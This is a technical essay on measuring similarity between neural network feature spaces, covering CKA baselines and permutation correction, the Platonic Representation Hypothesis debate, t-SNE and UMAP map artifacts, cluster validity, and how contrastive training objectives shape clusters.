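To see the effect of width, suppose two encoders each output 768 independent random numbers with variance 1. The true covariance between any feature of one and any feature of the other is zero. In a sample of $n$ images, however, chance gives each covariance a small value, whose square averages $1/(n-1)$. CKA adds up 768 × 768 = 589,824 of these squares, and squares cannot cancel out. With 1,000 images they come to about 590. The denominator, in the same units, is about 768 for the variances of the features plus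 another 590 for chance covariances within each space. CKA is therefore about 590/1,358, or 0.43, for two spaces that have nothing to do with each other. In general the baseline for such features is roughly

$$\mathrm{CKA}_0 \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. This is of order $d/n$ when there are many more images than features. With 10,000 images the baseline falls to 0.07. With 1,000 images and 4,096 features, the width of the largest DINOv3 model, it would be 0.80. Real features are correlated and vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers these figures.

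If two feature spaces are unrelated, an image's $k$ nearest neighbours in one are no more likely than any other images to be its neighbours in the second. The expected neighbour overlap for $n$ images is therefore $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width of the spaces. With ten neighbours and 1,000 images, this is 10/999, or about 0.01.

Depth can inflate similarity scores because researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 384 pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about three standard deviations above the average by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, unrelated models with 128 layers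 had higher best scores than unrelated models with two. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw scores can rise with model size even if the models' representations are not converging.

### Correcting by permutation

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline from the data by breaking the link between the two spaces:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the correct pairing, so that row $i$ in both tables comes from the same image.
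2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that the rows no longer match, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
3. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and find the threshold $\tau$ at the 95% point. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

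A CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.44 becomes 0.11, and a neighbour overlap of 0.14 with a threshold of 0.012 becomes 0.13, so the adjusted scores are much closer than the raw ones.

A researcher who reports the best score over all layer pairs needs to apply each shuffle to every layer, find the best pair again, and set the threshold from the resulting maximum scores. Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best brings back some of the inflation.

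*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) proposes a debiased version of CKA, which is a simpler way to correct for width alone. Its baseline is zero for any pair of layers, and its results closely match those of the permutation method.

The shuffled baseline is valid only if images are interchangeable. Ten scans of one patient are not interchangeable, and neither are neighbouring points on the surface of a brain, so comparisons with anatomy need null baselines that preserve spatial smoothness. The shuffled baseline is also easy to beat, because two encoders that recorded only the brightness of each photograph would represent the same photographs as similar. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), by Cui, Kumar and colleagues, provides a stricter test by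 using regression to remove the part of RSA and CKA that comes from similarities between the inputs themselves.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the current dispute about whether neural networks are becoming alike depends on these technical choices. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models by neighbour overlap and found more overlap among models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks than among models that did badly. They then took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each picture's ten nearest pictures in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest captions in a language model. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting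 text.

Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised world made up of discrete events. A contrastive learner treats observations that occur close together in time as positive pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns embeddings that satisfy

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together, and $c$ is a constant. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same dot products, apart from the constant.

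Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence fails in practice, since a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. They also leave open how to interpret their highest overlap, which was only 0.16 out of 1. Their argument implies agreement on all distances, but their experiments mainly measured agreement on neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected the scores by permutation. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

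### How local is a neighbour?

In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are not very local. A photograph of a beagle might have a horse among them if there are no other dogs. Two models can then produce the same neighbours simply because the collection contains no closer matches.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding items to the collection. The ten-neighbour overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. When they instead set the number of neighbours, $k$, to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62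 in the larger collections.

Image encoders agree with one another much more closely than they agree with language models, but they also share more of their training. For example, Koepke and colleagues found an RSA of about 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3, but DINOv3's developers used DINOv2 embeddings to choose its training images.

### Neighbours or distances?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA is global and also depends on how far apart the items are. To separate these differences, the paper uses a global measure that leaves out distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, and counts the links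 that two models' trees share.

After correction by permutation, this overlap also rose with the ability of the language model. They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight according to how well the two models agreed on its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

The distances are on a common scale, and $\tau$ (not the threshold above) sets how strict the test is. As the test became stricter, the upward trend flattened for both neighbours and spanning trees. You et al. conclude that models converge on local and global relations, but much less on distances. However, even their middle setting, $\tau = 0.01$, is severe, giving a link whose length differs by 10% between the models a weight below 0.0001. The flattening at that setting shows that models don't converge on nearly exact distances, but few people would expect them to.

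*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) replies to all these studies. It weakens the evidence from spanning trees, because this supposedly global measure turned out to be mostly local. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of the shared links in the models that Shi and colleagues tested. The remaining links overlapped more than chance would predict, but their overlap showed no clear trend with model size.

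### When the correction removes the trend

Shi and colleagues also argue that the permutation correction can itself remove a trend in CKA. The null baseline for a pair of layers is exactly

$$\mathrm{CKA}_0 = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

The participation ratio (PR) is the effective number of dimensions in which a layer's embeddings vary. For example, the PR is 50 if the embeddings vary equally in 50 dimensions and not at all in the others. The PR differs between layers, so the baseline does too. When a researcher corrects the best score over all layers, the layer pair with the highest baseline determines the threshold, even if the best real match is in a different pair.

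Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a corrected score of 0.33. A larger model has a best score of 0.50 from a layer pair whose own baseline is also 0.10, but another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.35, so its corrected score is 0.23. The larger model now seems less similar, although its best-matching layers agree more and have the same baseline.

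The table gives the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, before and after correcting the best score over layers.

| Language models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. This is a good reason not to treat the loss of the CKA trend as evidence against global convergence, but it is not strong evidence for convergence, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The team also made some wrong predictions based on their account. They expected the correction to weaken the Pythia trend by a set amount, but it did not. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend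 to survive if they corrected each layer pair before choosing the best, but it reversed again.

Both sides should be concerned that a small step in preparing the data can reverse the trend in similarity. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme feature values before scaling the vectors to length 1. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trend at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Even the evidence about neighbours, which remained after the permutation correction, can therefore depend on how researchers treat a few large values.

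The permutation test can still show whether a reported score could have come from unrelated spaces. It is less suited to comparing the amount of similarity across models of different sizes, for which debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance seems safer. On present evidence, vision and language models are more similar than chance would produce, mostly at the level of broad categories. Whether their overall geometry is converging remains open.

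### Agreement with people

A network's feature space can be compared with human judgements as well as with another network's features. In the THINGS project, people saw photographs of three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) used 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 objects, to estimate how similar people find each pair of objects, and compared the result with 27 models.

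RSA scores were about 0.4 for models trained with labels and for contrastive self-supervised models, about 0.5 for CLIP and about 0.1 for MAE. But an RSA of 0.4 could come from agreement on broad groups alone. If people and an encoder both put animals far from vehicles, many of the distances will agree, even if the encoder mixes up the animals.

Takahashi and colleagues therefore removed the names of the objects and had an algorithm match objects in the human space to objects in the model's space using only the distances within each space. If the fine structure agrees, the algorithm should match a beagle to a beagle. The best CLIP models got around 20% of the objects right, and some models trained with labels got around 10%. No self-supervised model did better than chance. In the most favourable of the algorithm's 500 attempts for each model, the contrastive self-supervised models matched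 about 25% of objects to one from the right category, such as animals or tools, against about 15% by chance.

Takahashi and colleagues take this as evidence that language helps models learn to make fine distinctions the way people do. But the models also differed in their training data, and the self-supervised ones were SimCLR, SEER and MAE, with none from the DINO family. The algorithm also often failed for models trained with labels or captions unless the team chose the most favourable attempt, so a failure to match is weaker evidence than a success.

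In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a feature space different encoders share. For each of 162 vision models, they broke down the similarities between 22,248 photographs into 50 dimensions, then measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other models. Shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind, such as animals or food. People could see no pattern in 78% of the least shared ones. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. It also predicted activity in a visual area of the macaque brain better than the other half did.

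Two of the findings fit the Platonic hypothesis badly, although the result otherwise looks like support for it. The models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs did not correlate with how many of their dimensions were shared, whereas Huh and colleagues expect more capable models to be more alike. The dimensions unique to one model also contributed as much to its similarities as the shared ones did. Mahner and colleagues note that most of their models were trained on tasks that people find useful, which alone could make the models resemble people.

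Agreement between encoders makes it unlikely that a structure is an accident of one training run or network design, but it doesn't show that the structure is true of the things in the photographs. If people usually photograph both huskies and Saint Bernards in snow, ten encoders trained on web photographs may all place the two breeds close together for that reason alone. An eleventh encoder trained on the same photographs would add almost no evidence. An encoder trained on studio portraits of dogs would be a much better test, because it could not have learned the link from the snow.

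## Clusters and two-dimensional maps

If an encoder places huskies and Saint Bernards close together because people photograph both in snow, a clustering algorithm may group the two breeds, and a two-dimensional plot may show them as a separate island. Researchers often take such islands as evidence that an encoder has found categories without labels.

### What a cluster is

A cluster in feature space is a set of embeddings that are closer to one another than to embeddings outside the set. The most common algorithm for finding clusters is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres. It assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

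The silhouette score measures how well separated the resulting clusters are. For each embedding $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score for a whole clustering is the average over all embeddings. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the clusters are barely separated.

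Clusters can have a high silhouette score even when there are no gaps between them. Suppose an encoder recorded only how light a dog's coat is, and a thousand dogs were spread evenly from black to white. Their embeddings would be evenly spaced along a line. With $k = 2$, k-means would cut the line in the middle, and the silhouette score would be about 0.63, although no gap separates the dark dogs from the light ones.

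Someone who reports clusters may therefore be making any of four claims:

- An algorithm can partition the embeddings into groups.
- Gaps separate the groups, with few embeddings in between.
- The partition is stable, so new samples or another run of the algorithm would give much the same groups.
- The partition matches labels that people have assigned, such as breeds.

An algorithm can partition the line of dogs, and the cut would fall in nearly the same place for a new sample, so the partition is stable. But the line has no gaps, and the partition matches breeds only to the extent that breeds differ in colour.

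Researchers often choose $k$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best score. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) did this for DINOv3 features with the Davies-Bouldin score, which compares the spread of neighbouring clusters with the distance between their centres (lower is better). The score stayed between 1.717 and 1.737 for every $k$ from 3 to 10, and was lowest at 5. A difference of about 1% is hardly evidence that the features contain five groups, though five clusters may work well enough for the method.

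### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

t-SNE and UMAP produce most of the two-dimensional maps in this field. Both identify which embeddings are neighbours, then arrange points on a page so that neighbours are close together.

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. Given embeddings $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, it finds map positions $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ as follows:

1. For each embedding $i$, turn its distances to the others into probabilities that add up to one:

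$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

2. Choose each width $\sigma_i$ so that every embedding has the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, often to about 30.
3. Average the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.
4. Define similar probabilities on the map, with $q_{ij}$ proportional to $1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$.
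5. Move the map points step by step to reduce $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, which is large when neighbours in feature space are far apart on the map. Most programs multiply the $p_{ij}$ by a constant in the early steps ("early exaggeration"), which helps groups to form.

Because t-SNE adapts its kernel width to each embedding, it expands dense groups and contracts sparse ones. The size of a cluster on the map is therefore a poor guide to how varied its photographs are.

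*UMAP* (2018) describes a similar procedure based on a graph:

1. Find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each embedding $i$, and let $\rho_i$ be the distance to the closest.
2. Give the link from $i$ to each neighbour $j$ the weight $\exp(-(d_{ij}-\rho_i)/\sigma_i)$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. Choose $\sigma_i$ so that the weights from $i$ add up to $\log_2 k$.
3. Merge the weights $w_{ij}$ and $w_{ji}$ of the two directions into $w_{ij}+w_{ji}-w_{ij}w_{ji}$.
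4. Compute starting positions from the graph, then repeatedly pull linked points together and push randomly chosen pairs apart.

The link to an embedding's nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away that neighbour is.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

t-SNE disregards a good deal of information about distance. Suppose we add the same constant $C$ to the squared distance between every two embeddings. The probabilities become

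$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in every term, so it cancels. This holds for any width, so t-SNE also selects the same widths. All the $p_{ij}$ are therefore unchanged, and t-SNE produces the same map from the same starting positions.

For example, if two groups of equal size have a distance of 1 between any two members of the same group and 3 between members of different groups, the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to $\sqrt{1001} \approx 31.64$ within groups and $\sqrt{1009} \approx 31.76$ between them. The silhouette score falls to about 0.004, although the map still shows the same two clusters.

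*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that for any dataset and any division of it into clusters, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's, and t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from both. Even a map with a perfect silhouette of 1 could come from data with a silhouette barely above 0.

They built such an impostor for a well-known set of measurements of 2,638 single cells. The maps of the original and the impostor were hard to tell apart, although the impostor's cells were all nearly the same distance from one another. The impostor kept the order of the distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours as before. Its map correctly showed which cells belonged together but was misleading about how far apart the groups were.

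UMAP subtracts plain distances in step 2, so it would cancel a constant added to every plain distance, but not a constant $C$ added to every squared distance. If $C$ is large, a distance $d$ becomes roughly $\sqrt{C} + d^2/(2\sqrt{C})$. Subtracting $\rho_i$ removes the $\sqrt{C}$, and dividing by $\sigma_i$ cancels the factor of $1/(2\sqrt{C})$, so the weights come to depend on squared distances instead of plain ones. The neighbours stay the same. This fits what Bergam and colleagues saw when they ran UMAP on the impostor cells, where the clusters looked much the same but moved to different places.

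### Unstable maps and hidden outliers

If rescaling the data and adding a constant both leave the map unchanged, we can make the distances in any dataset nearly equal without changing its map, by shrinking the data and then adding a constant. Bergam and colleagues conclude that every map t-SNE can draw can come from data points that are arbitrarily close to equidistant. As an illustration, they took 200 equidistant points and changed the distances by at most about 1%. Both t-SNE and UMAP drew strikingly different maps depending on the changes.

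Adding a single point can also make the clusters in a t-SNE map disappear. The team drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two separate clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared. In a round cloud with many dimensions, the squared distance from a point to the centre is about half the squared distance between two typical points. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took up much of the probability that t-SNE assigns to each point's neighbours. A plot from principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, hardly changed. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, but several such points changed the shapes of its clusters.

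The team designed these small changes and chose where to put the extra points, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary image collections produce unstable maps.

Hidden outliers are a more common problem. Because each embedding's probabilities add up to one however far away the others are, t-SNE pulls even an extreme outlier towards them. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large dataset, t-SNE cannot separate one point from the rest by a gap of more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 map units, if the rest are less than one unit wide). In their experiments, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times the width. In financial data on 5,050 users, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudsters apart, but t-SNE mixed them with everyone else. UMAP also hides outliers, and tends to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE leaves them at the edge. A photograph of a fire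 engine in a collection of dog photographs could therefore appear in a cluster of beagles.

### Why maps often work anyway

There are also proofs in t-SNE's favour. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, call a cluster visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the map as either is from a point outside the cluster. They prove that t-SNE with early exaggeration very probably makes every cluster visible if no cluster is too small and the data meet two conditions for some $\gamma > 0$. Each cluster has a typical squared distance $b$ such that:

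- No two members have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each member is within $b$ of at least 51% of its cluster.
- The squared distance between members of two different clusters is at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times the larger of their values of $b$.

The gap therefore has to be large compared with the variation in distances within clusters, but it can be small compared with the distances themselves. The example above meets both conditions even after we add 1,000. With 1,000 points and $\gamma = 0.001$, the squared distance between groups has to be at least about 1,008, and it is 1,009. The two theorems are consistent in this case. Arora and colleagues show that t-SNE displays groups of this kind, and Bergam and colleagues show that the display does not reveal the silhouette.

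The guarantee covers only data that meet certain conditions. In *EmbedOR*, Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) give simple examples of separate groups that fail these conditions, and they know of no comparable result for UMAP. They also warn that both methods can split a connected region into separate clusters.

t-SNE ignores a constant added to all the squared distances, which can even be an advantage. Suppose two round groups in 10,000 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and their centres are 40 apart. The groups don't overlap along the line between their centres. But random variation in the other dimensions puts two members of the same group about 141 apart and members of different groups about 147 apart, so the silhouette is only about 0.04. This variation adds a roughly constant 20,000 to each squared distance, which is nearly all of it. t-SNE cancels that constant,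 so the difference between the groups has much more effect on the map.

This may help explain why clustering often works better after UMAP. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, clustered 26 image datasets using encoders that had trained only on ImageNet-1k, including DINO, MAE and MoCo-v3 (a contrastive model). They measured agreement with people's labels by adjusted mutual information:

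$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U;V)-\mathbb{E}[I(U;V)]}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H(U)+H(V))-\mathbb{E}[I(U;V)]}$$

Here $U$ is the clustering, $V$ the labels, $I$ their mutual information and $H$ the entropy of each. The expected value $\mathbb{E}[I(U;V)]$ is the average mutual information for random groups of the same sizes, so AMI is about 0 for a random clustering and 1 for a perfect match.

Lowe and colleagues found that, for most trained encoders, clusters matched the labels best when the features were first reduced with UMAP. Any number of dimensions from 5 to 200 worked about equally well. The exceptions were MAE, which mostly did better with PCA, and spectral clustering, which already builds its own graph of neighbours. They take this as a sign that the embeddings lie on a curved surface with few dimensions, which can be traced through nearest neighbours but not with straight-line distances.

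They also found that the silhouette score rises and falls with AMI across encoders and datasets, more closely after UMAP than before. They recommend the silhouette in UMAP space as a substitute for AMI when there are no labels. This seems a reasonable way to rank encoders, but it can't show that a particular collection has gaps, because UMAP may have widened them. The datasets came with categories, whereas a researcher exploring new images can't assume that categories exist.

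### Testing the four claims

The number of clusters found in the embeddings depends heavily on the algorithm. Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026), in *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, ran DINOv3 on wildlife camera photographs, with 200 photographs of each of 30 species at a time. They compared two algorithms that find dense regions in the t-SNE map without being given the number of clusters. HDBSCAN found about 35 clusters and DBSCAN about 250. When some species had thousands of photographs and others only a few dozen, the same HDBSCAN settings gave 300 to 400 clusters for the 30 species.

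Evidence for gaps between clusters should come from the original features. Markoff and colleagues themselves note that clusters found on a t-SNE map partly reflect the projection. HDBSCAN's agreement with the species labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.819 on the raw DINOv3 features to 0.943 on the map. But a hierarchical algorithm set to find 30 clusters scored 0.920 on the raw features, so most of the match with species did not come from t-SNE.

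A silhouette score on the original features also needs a null baseline. One option is to generate points from a single Gaussian distribution with the same spread and correlations as the real features, cluster them in the same way, and check whether the real data score higher. *ClimateVID* (2026) reports silhouettes below 0.1 for climate videos from social media and suggests that the videos may not form discrete categories. Random variation in many dimensions can also produce scores this low, so they are ambiguous. To check existing maps, Saidi and colleagues offer a distance that follows chains of neighbours and penalises links that act as bottlenecks. If two islands on a map are close by this distance, the map has probably split a single group.

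Researchers can test whether clusters are stable by repeating the whole procedure with new samples, random seeds and settings. Markoff and colleagues drew ten samples and inspected the small clusters that DBSCAN found within species. Wolf pups formed their own cluster in all ten samples, and so did wolves in snow, with photographs from at least seven cameras each time. The snow cluster is as stable as the one for pups, but it reflects where and when the cameras took the pictures. Clusters can also recur because the training objective favours them.

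Agreement with labels depends on which labels the researcher chooses. On photographs of plants and animals, Lowe and colleagues found the highest AMI for broad groups such as classes and orders, and much lower values for species. For house numbers, the clusters followed the digits' colour and font more than their values. Backgrounds also affect agreement. They clustered images from an existing test set that combines objects with backgrounds from other photographs. When the backgrounds came from random categories instead of the object's own category, AMI fell from 65% to 44% for MoCo-v3 and from 73% to 61% for DINO (both vision transformers).

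If the expected groups are missing from a map, the cause may be the features, the settings or the drawing. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate these by checking the graph of neighbours before t-SNE or UMAP draws anything. Each point's precision is the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label:

$$\mathrm{precision}(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \,:\, \text{same label}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}}$$

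The sums run over the points linked to $i$. Recall measures how many of the points with the same label as $i$ are linked to it. A graph with few neighbours tends to have high precision, so researchers need both measures. If both are high and the map still mixes the breeds, the mixing comes from how the map was drawn. If both stay low for every number of neighbours, the distances between the features probably don't separate the breeds.

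These measures test agreement with labels, not the size of the gaps between clusters. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's link weights unchanged, so an impostor dataset made this way gets exactly the same precision and recall as the original.

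## Clusters produced by the training objective

The training objective can produce clusters that are separated in the embedding space itself, not just in a plot of it. It can affect how many clusters form, how large they are and which photographs they contain.

### One cluster per photograph

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that contrastive losses such as SimCLR's reward two properties. Alignment means that the two views in a positive pair have nearby embeddings. Uniformity means that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the sphere of vectors of length 1. They measure the two as

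$$L_{\mathrm{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\; e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of view $x$, and $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants. The first average is over positive pairs and the second is over random pairs, and lower values are better for both. Wang and Isola prove that as the number of negatives grows, the contrastive loss approaches the sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimises one, and perfect uniformity, if an encoder can achieve it, minimises the other.

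No encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite training set. Perfect alignment gives every view of a photograph the same vector, so a thousand photographs occupy at most a thousand points, which cannot cover a sphere evenly. An encoder can still do well on both measures by keeping the views of each photograph together and moving different photographs apart, which produces a tight cluster for each photograph.

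Neither property requires the embeddings of two beagles to be close together. Suppose the training set has two photographs of beagles and two of fire engines, and the embeddings lie on a circle. The most even arrangement puts the four photographs at the corners of a square. The loss is the same whether the beagles are at neighbouring or opposite corners, but a linear probe can separate them from the fire engines only if they are at neighbouring corners. If they are at opposite corners, the average embedding of each class is at the centre of the circle. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, prove more generally that an encoder can minimise the contrastive loss while a classifier that uses the class averages does barely better than guessing.

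### How photographs join into classes

Real encoders do much better than that, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the augmentations. Crops of two different cars may both show little more than a tyre. If training brings every positive pair within a distance $\varepsilon$, any other view of the first car is within $\varepsilon$ of the tyre crop, and so is any other view of the second car. These views of the two cars are therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, although they never formed a positive pair. A chain of such overlaps can join a whole class.

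Crops from two photographs are almost never identical, so in practice this argument also requires a network that gives similar crops similar embeddings. It also implies that augmentations can join photographs that don't belong together, and Zhang and colleagues warn that views from different classes also start to overlap if the augmentations are too strong. The clusters therefore depend on the choice of augmentations as well as on what the photographs show.

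Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, offer a different explanation. They compare a slightly modified SimCLR loss with a version that uses labels to remove photographs of the same class from the negatives. With $C$ classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most

$$\log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

which is about 0.07 for 100 classes. They present this as a reason why contrastive learning finds classes without labels. But the bound holds for every labelling with classes of that size, as they point out themselves. It would hold equally if someone shuffled the labels so that each "class" was a random mixture of beagles, bananas and fire engines. It therefore can't explain why the clusters match the classes that people use.

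### Views first, classes later

In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tracked both kinds of clustering during training. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained mainly with VICReg, a method without negatives. The invariance term in VICReg's loss pulls the views of a photograph together. The regularisation prevents collapse by keeping the variance of each feature high and the correlations between features low.

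To measure clustering by photograph, the team took 500 photographs, made 100 altered copies of each, and treated every photograph as its own class. They then assigned each copy to the nearest class average. At the end of training, nearly 100% of these assignments were correct. When they used the same method with the 100 real classes, about 41% were correct, even on the training images. Clustering by photograph increased mostly early in training and then levelled off, while clustering by class kept improving.

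They also tested whether the encoder favoured meaningful classes over arbitrary ones. They took the alternative labels from the outputs of a separate classifier at different stages of its training. Before training, this classifier sorts photographs consistently but arbitrarily, and by the end its labels match the true classes. During VICReg training, linear probes on the encoder's features became steadily better at predicting labels close to the true classes, but hardly improved on the arbitrary ones. Since the arbitrary labels could also be computed from the pixels, this is good evidence that training favours some groupings over others, which the bound of Luthra and colleagues does not establish.

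Ben-Shaul and colleagues conclude that regularisation drives the clustering by class, because the invariance term stopped improving early while the regularisation term and classification accuracy improved together. They say it remains unclear how regularisation produces semantic clusters. Their evidence is suggestive, but both terms were active throughout training, so it does not show what either would do alone. Regularisation without invariance would not be enough, because a network can produce varied, uncorrelated features that carry no information about the image.

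Weng and colleagues later compared the encoder's output, which the loss doesn't act on directly, with the projection head's output. For most methods, the encoder's output formed clearer class clusters, with higher silhouette scores and a better match to the class labels. The exceptions included SwAV, which sorts the head's outputs into clusters as part of its training. During training on CIFAR-100, clustering in the encoder's output improved throughout, but clustering in the head's output got worse towards the end. This decline fits the idea that a contrastive loss, taken to its limit, separates every photograph from every other.

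The class clusters are also loose. Luthra and colleagues found that contrastive training reduced the variation along the line between two class averages about tenfold, relative to the distance between them, but reduced the total variation only modestly. A linear probe can separate two classes accurately when the variation along that line is small, even if neither class forms a compact cluster.

### A preference for equal sizes

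Many training objectives also favour clusters of similar size. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, show this most directly for MSN, which sorts images into prototypes much as DINO does. For each image, the network outputs probabilities over $K$ prototypes, and the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n^+, p_n) - \lambda H(\bar p)$$

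The first term is the cross-entropy between the probabilities for two views of image $n$, which is small if the network confidently assigns both to the same prototype. In the second term, $\bar p$ is the average of the probabilities over all images, and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. This term lowers the loss most when every prototype receives an equal share of the images, because the entropy $H(\bar p)$ is then largest.

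SwAV goes further and requires every batch to be divided equally among the prototypes. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the DINO family, notes that DINOv2 adopted this balancing step. VICReg has no prototypes, but Assran and colleagues prove that its loss amounts to a form of k-means when the invariance term is weighted much more heavily than the others. The same is true of SimCLR under further assumptions. K-means works best on round clusters of similar size but does not force the sizes to be equal, so the preference for equal sizes is weaker in these methods.

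Suppose an encoder trains on 900 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, and has two prototypes. Separating the cats from the dogs gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.33. If half of the photographs of each animal show it indoors, separating indoor from outdoor photographs gives equal shares and an entropy of 0.69. The balancing term therefore favours the indoor/outdoor split over the cat/dog split. If the method requires two clusters of exactly 500, it cannot separate the cats from the dogs, because any cluster with dogs in it must also contain at least 400 cats.

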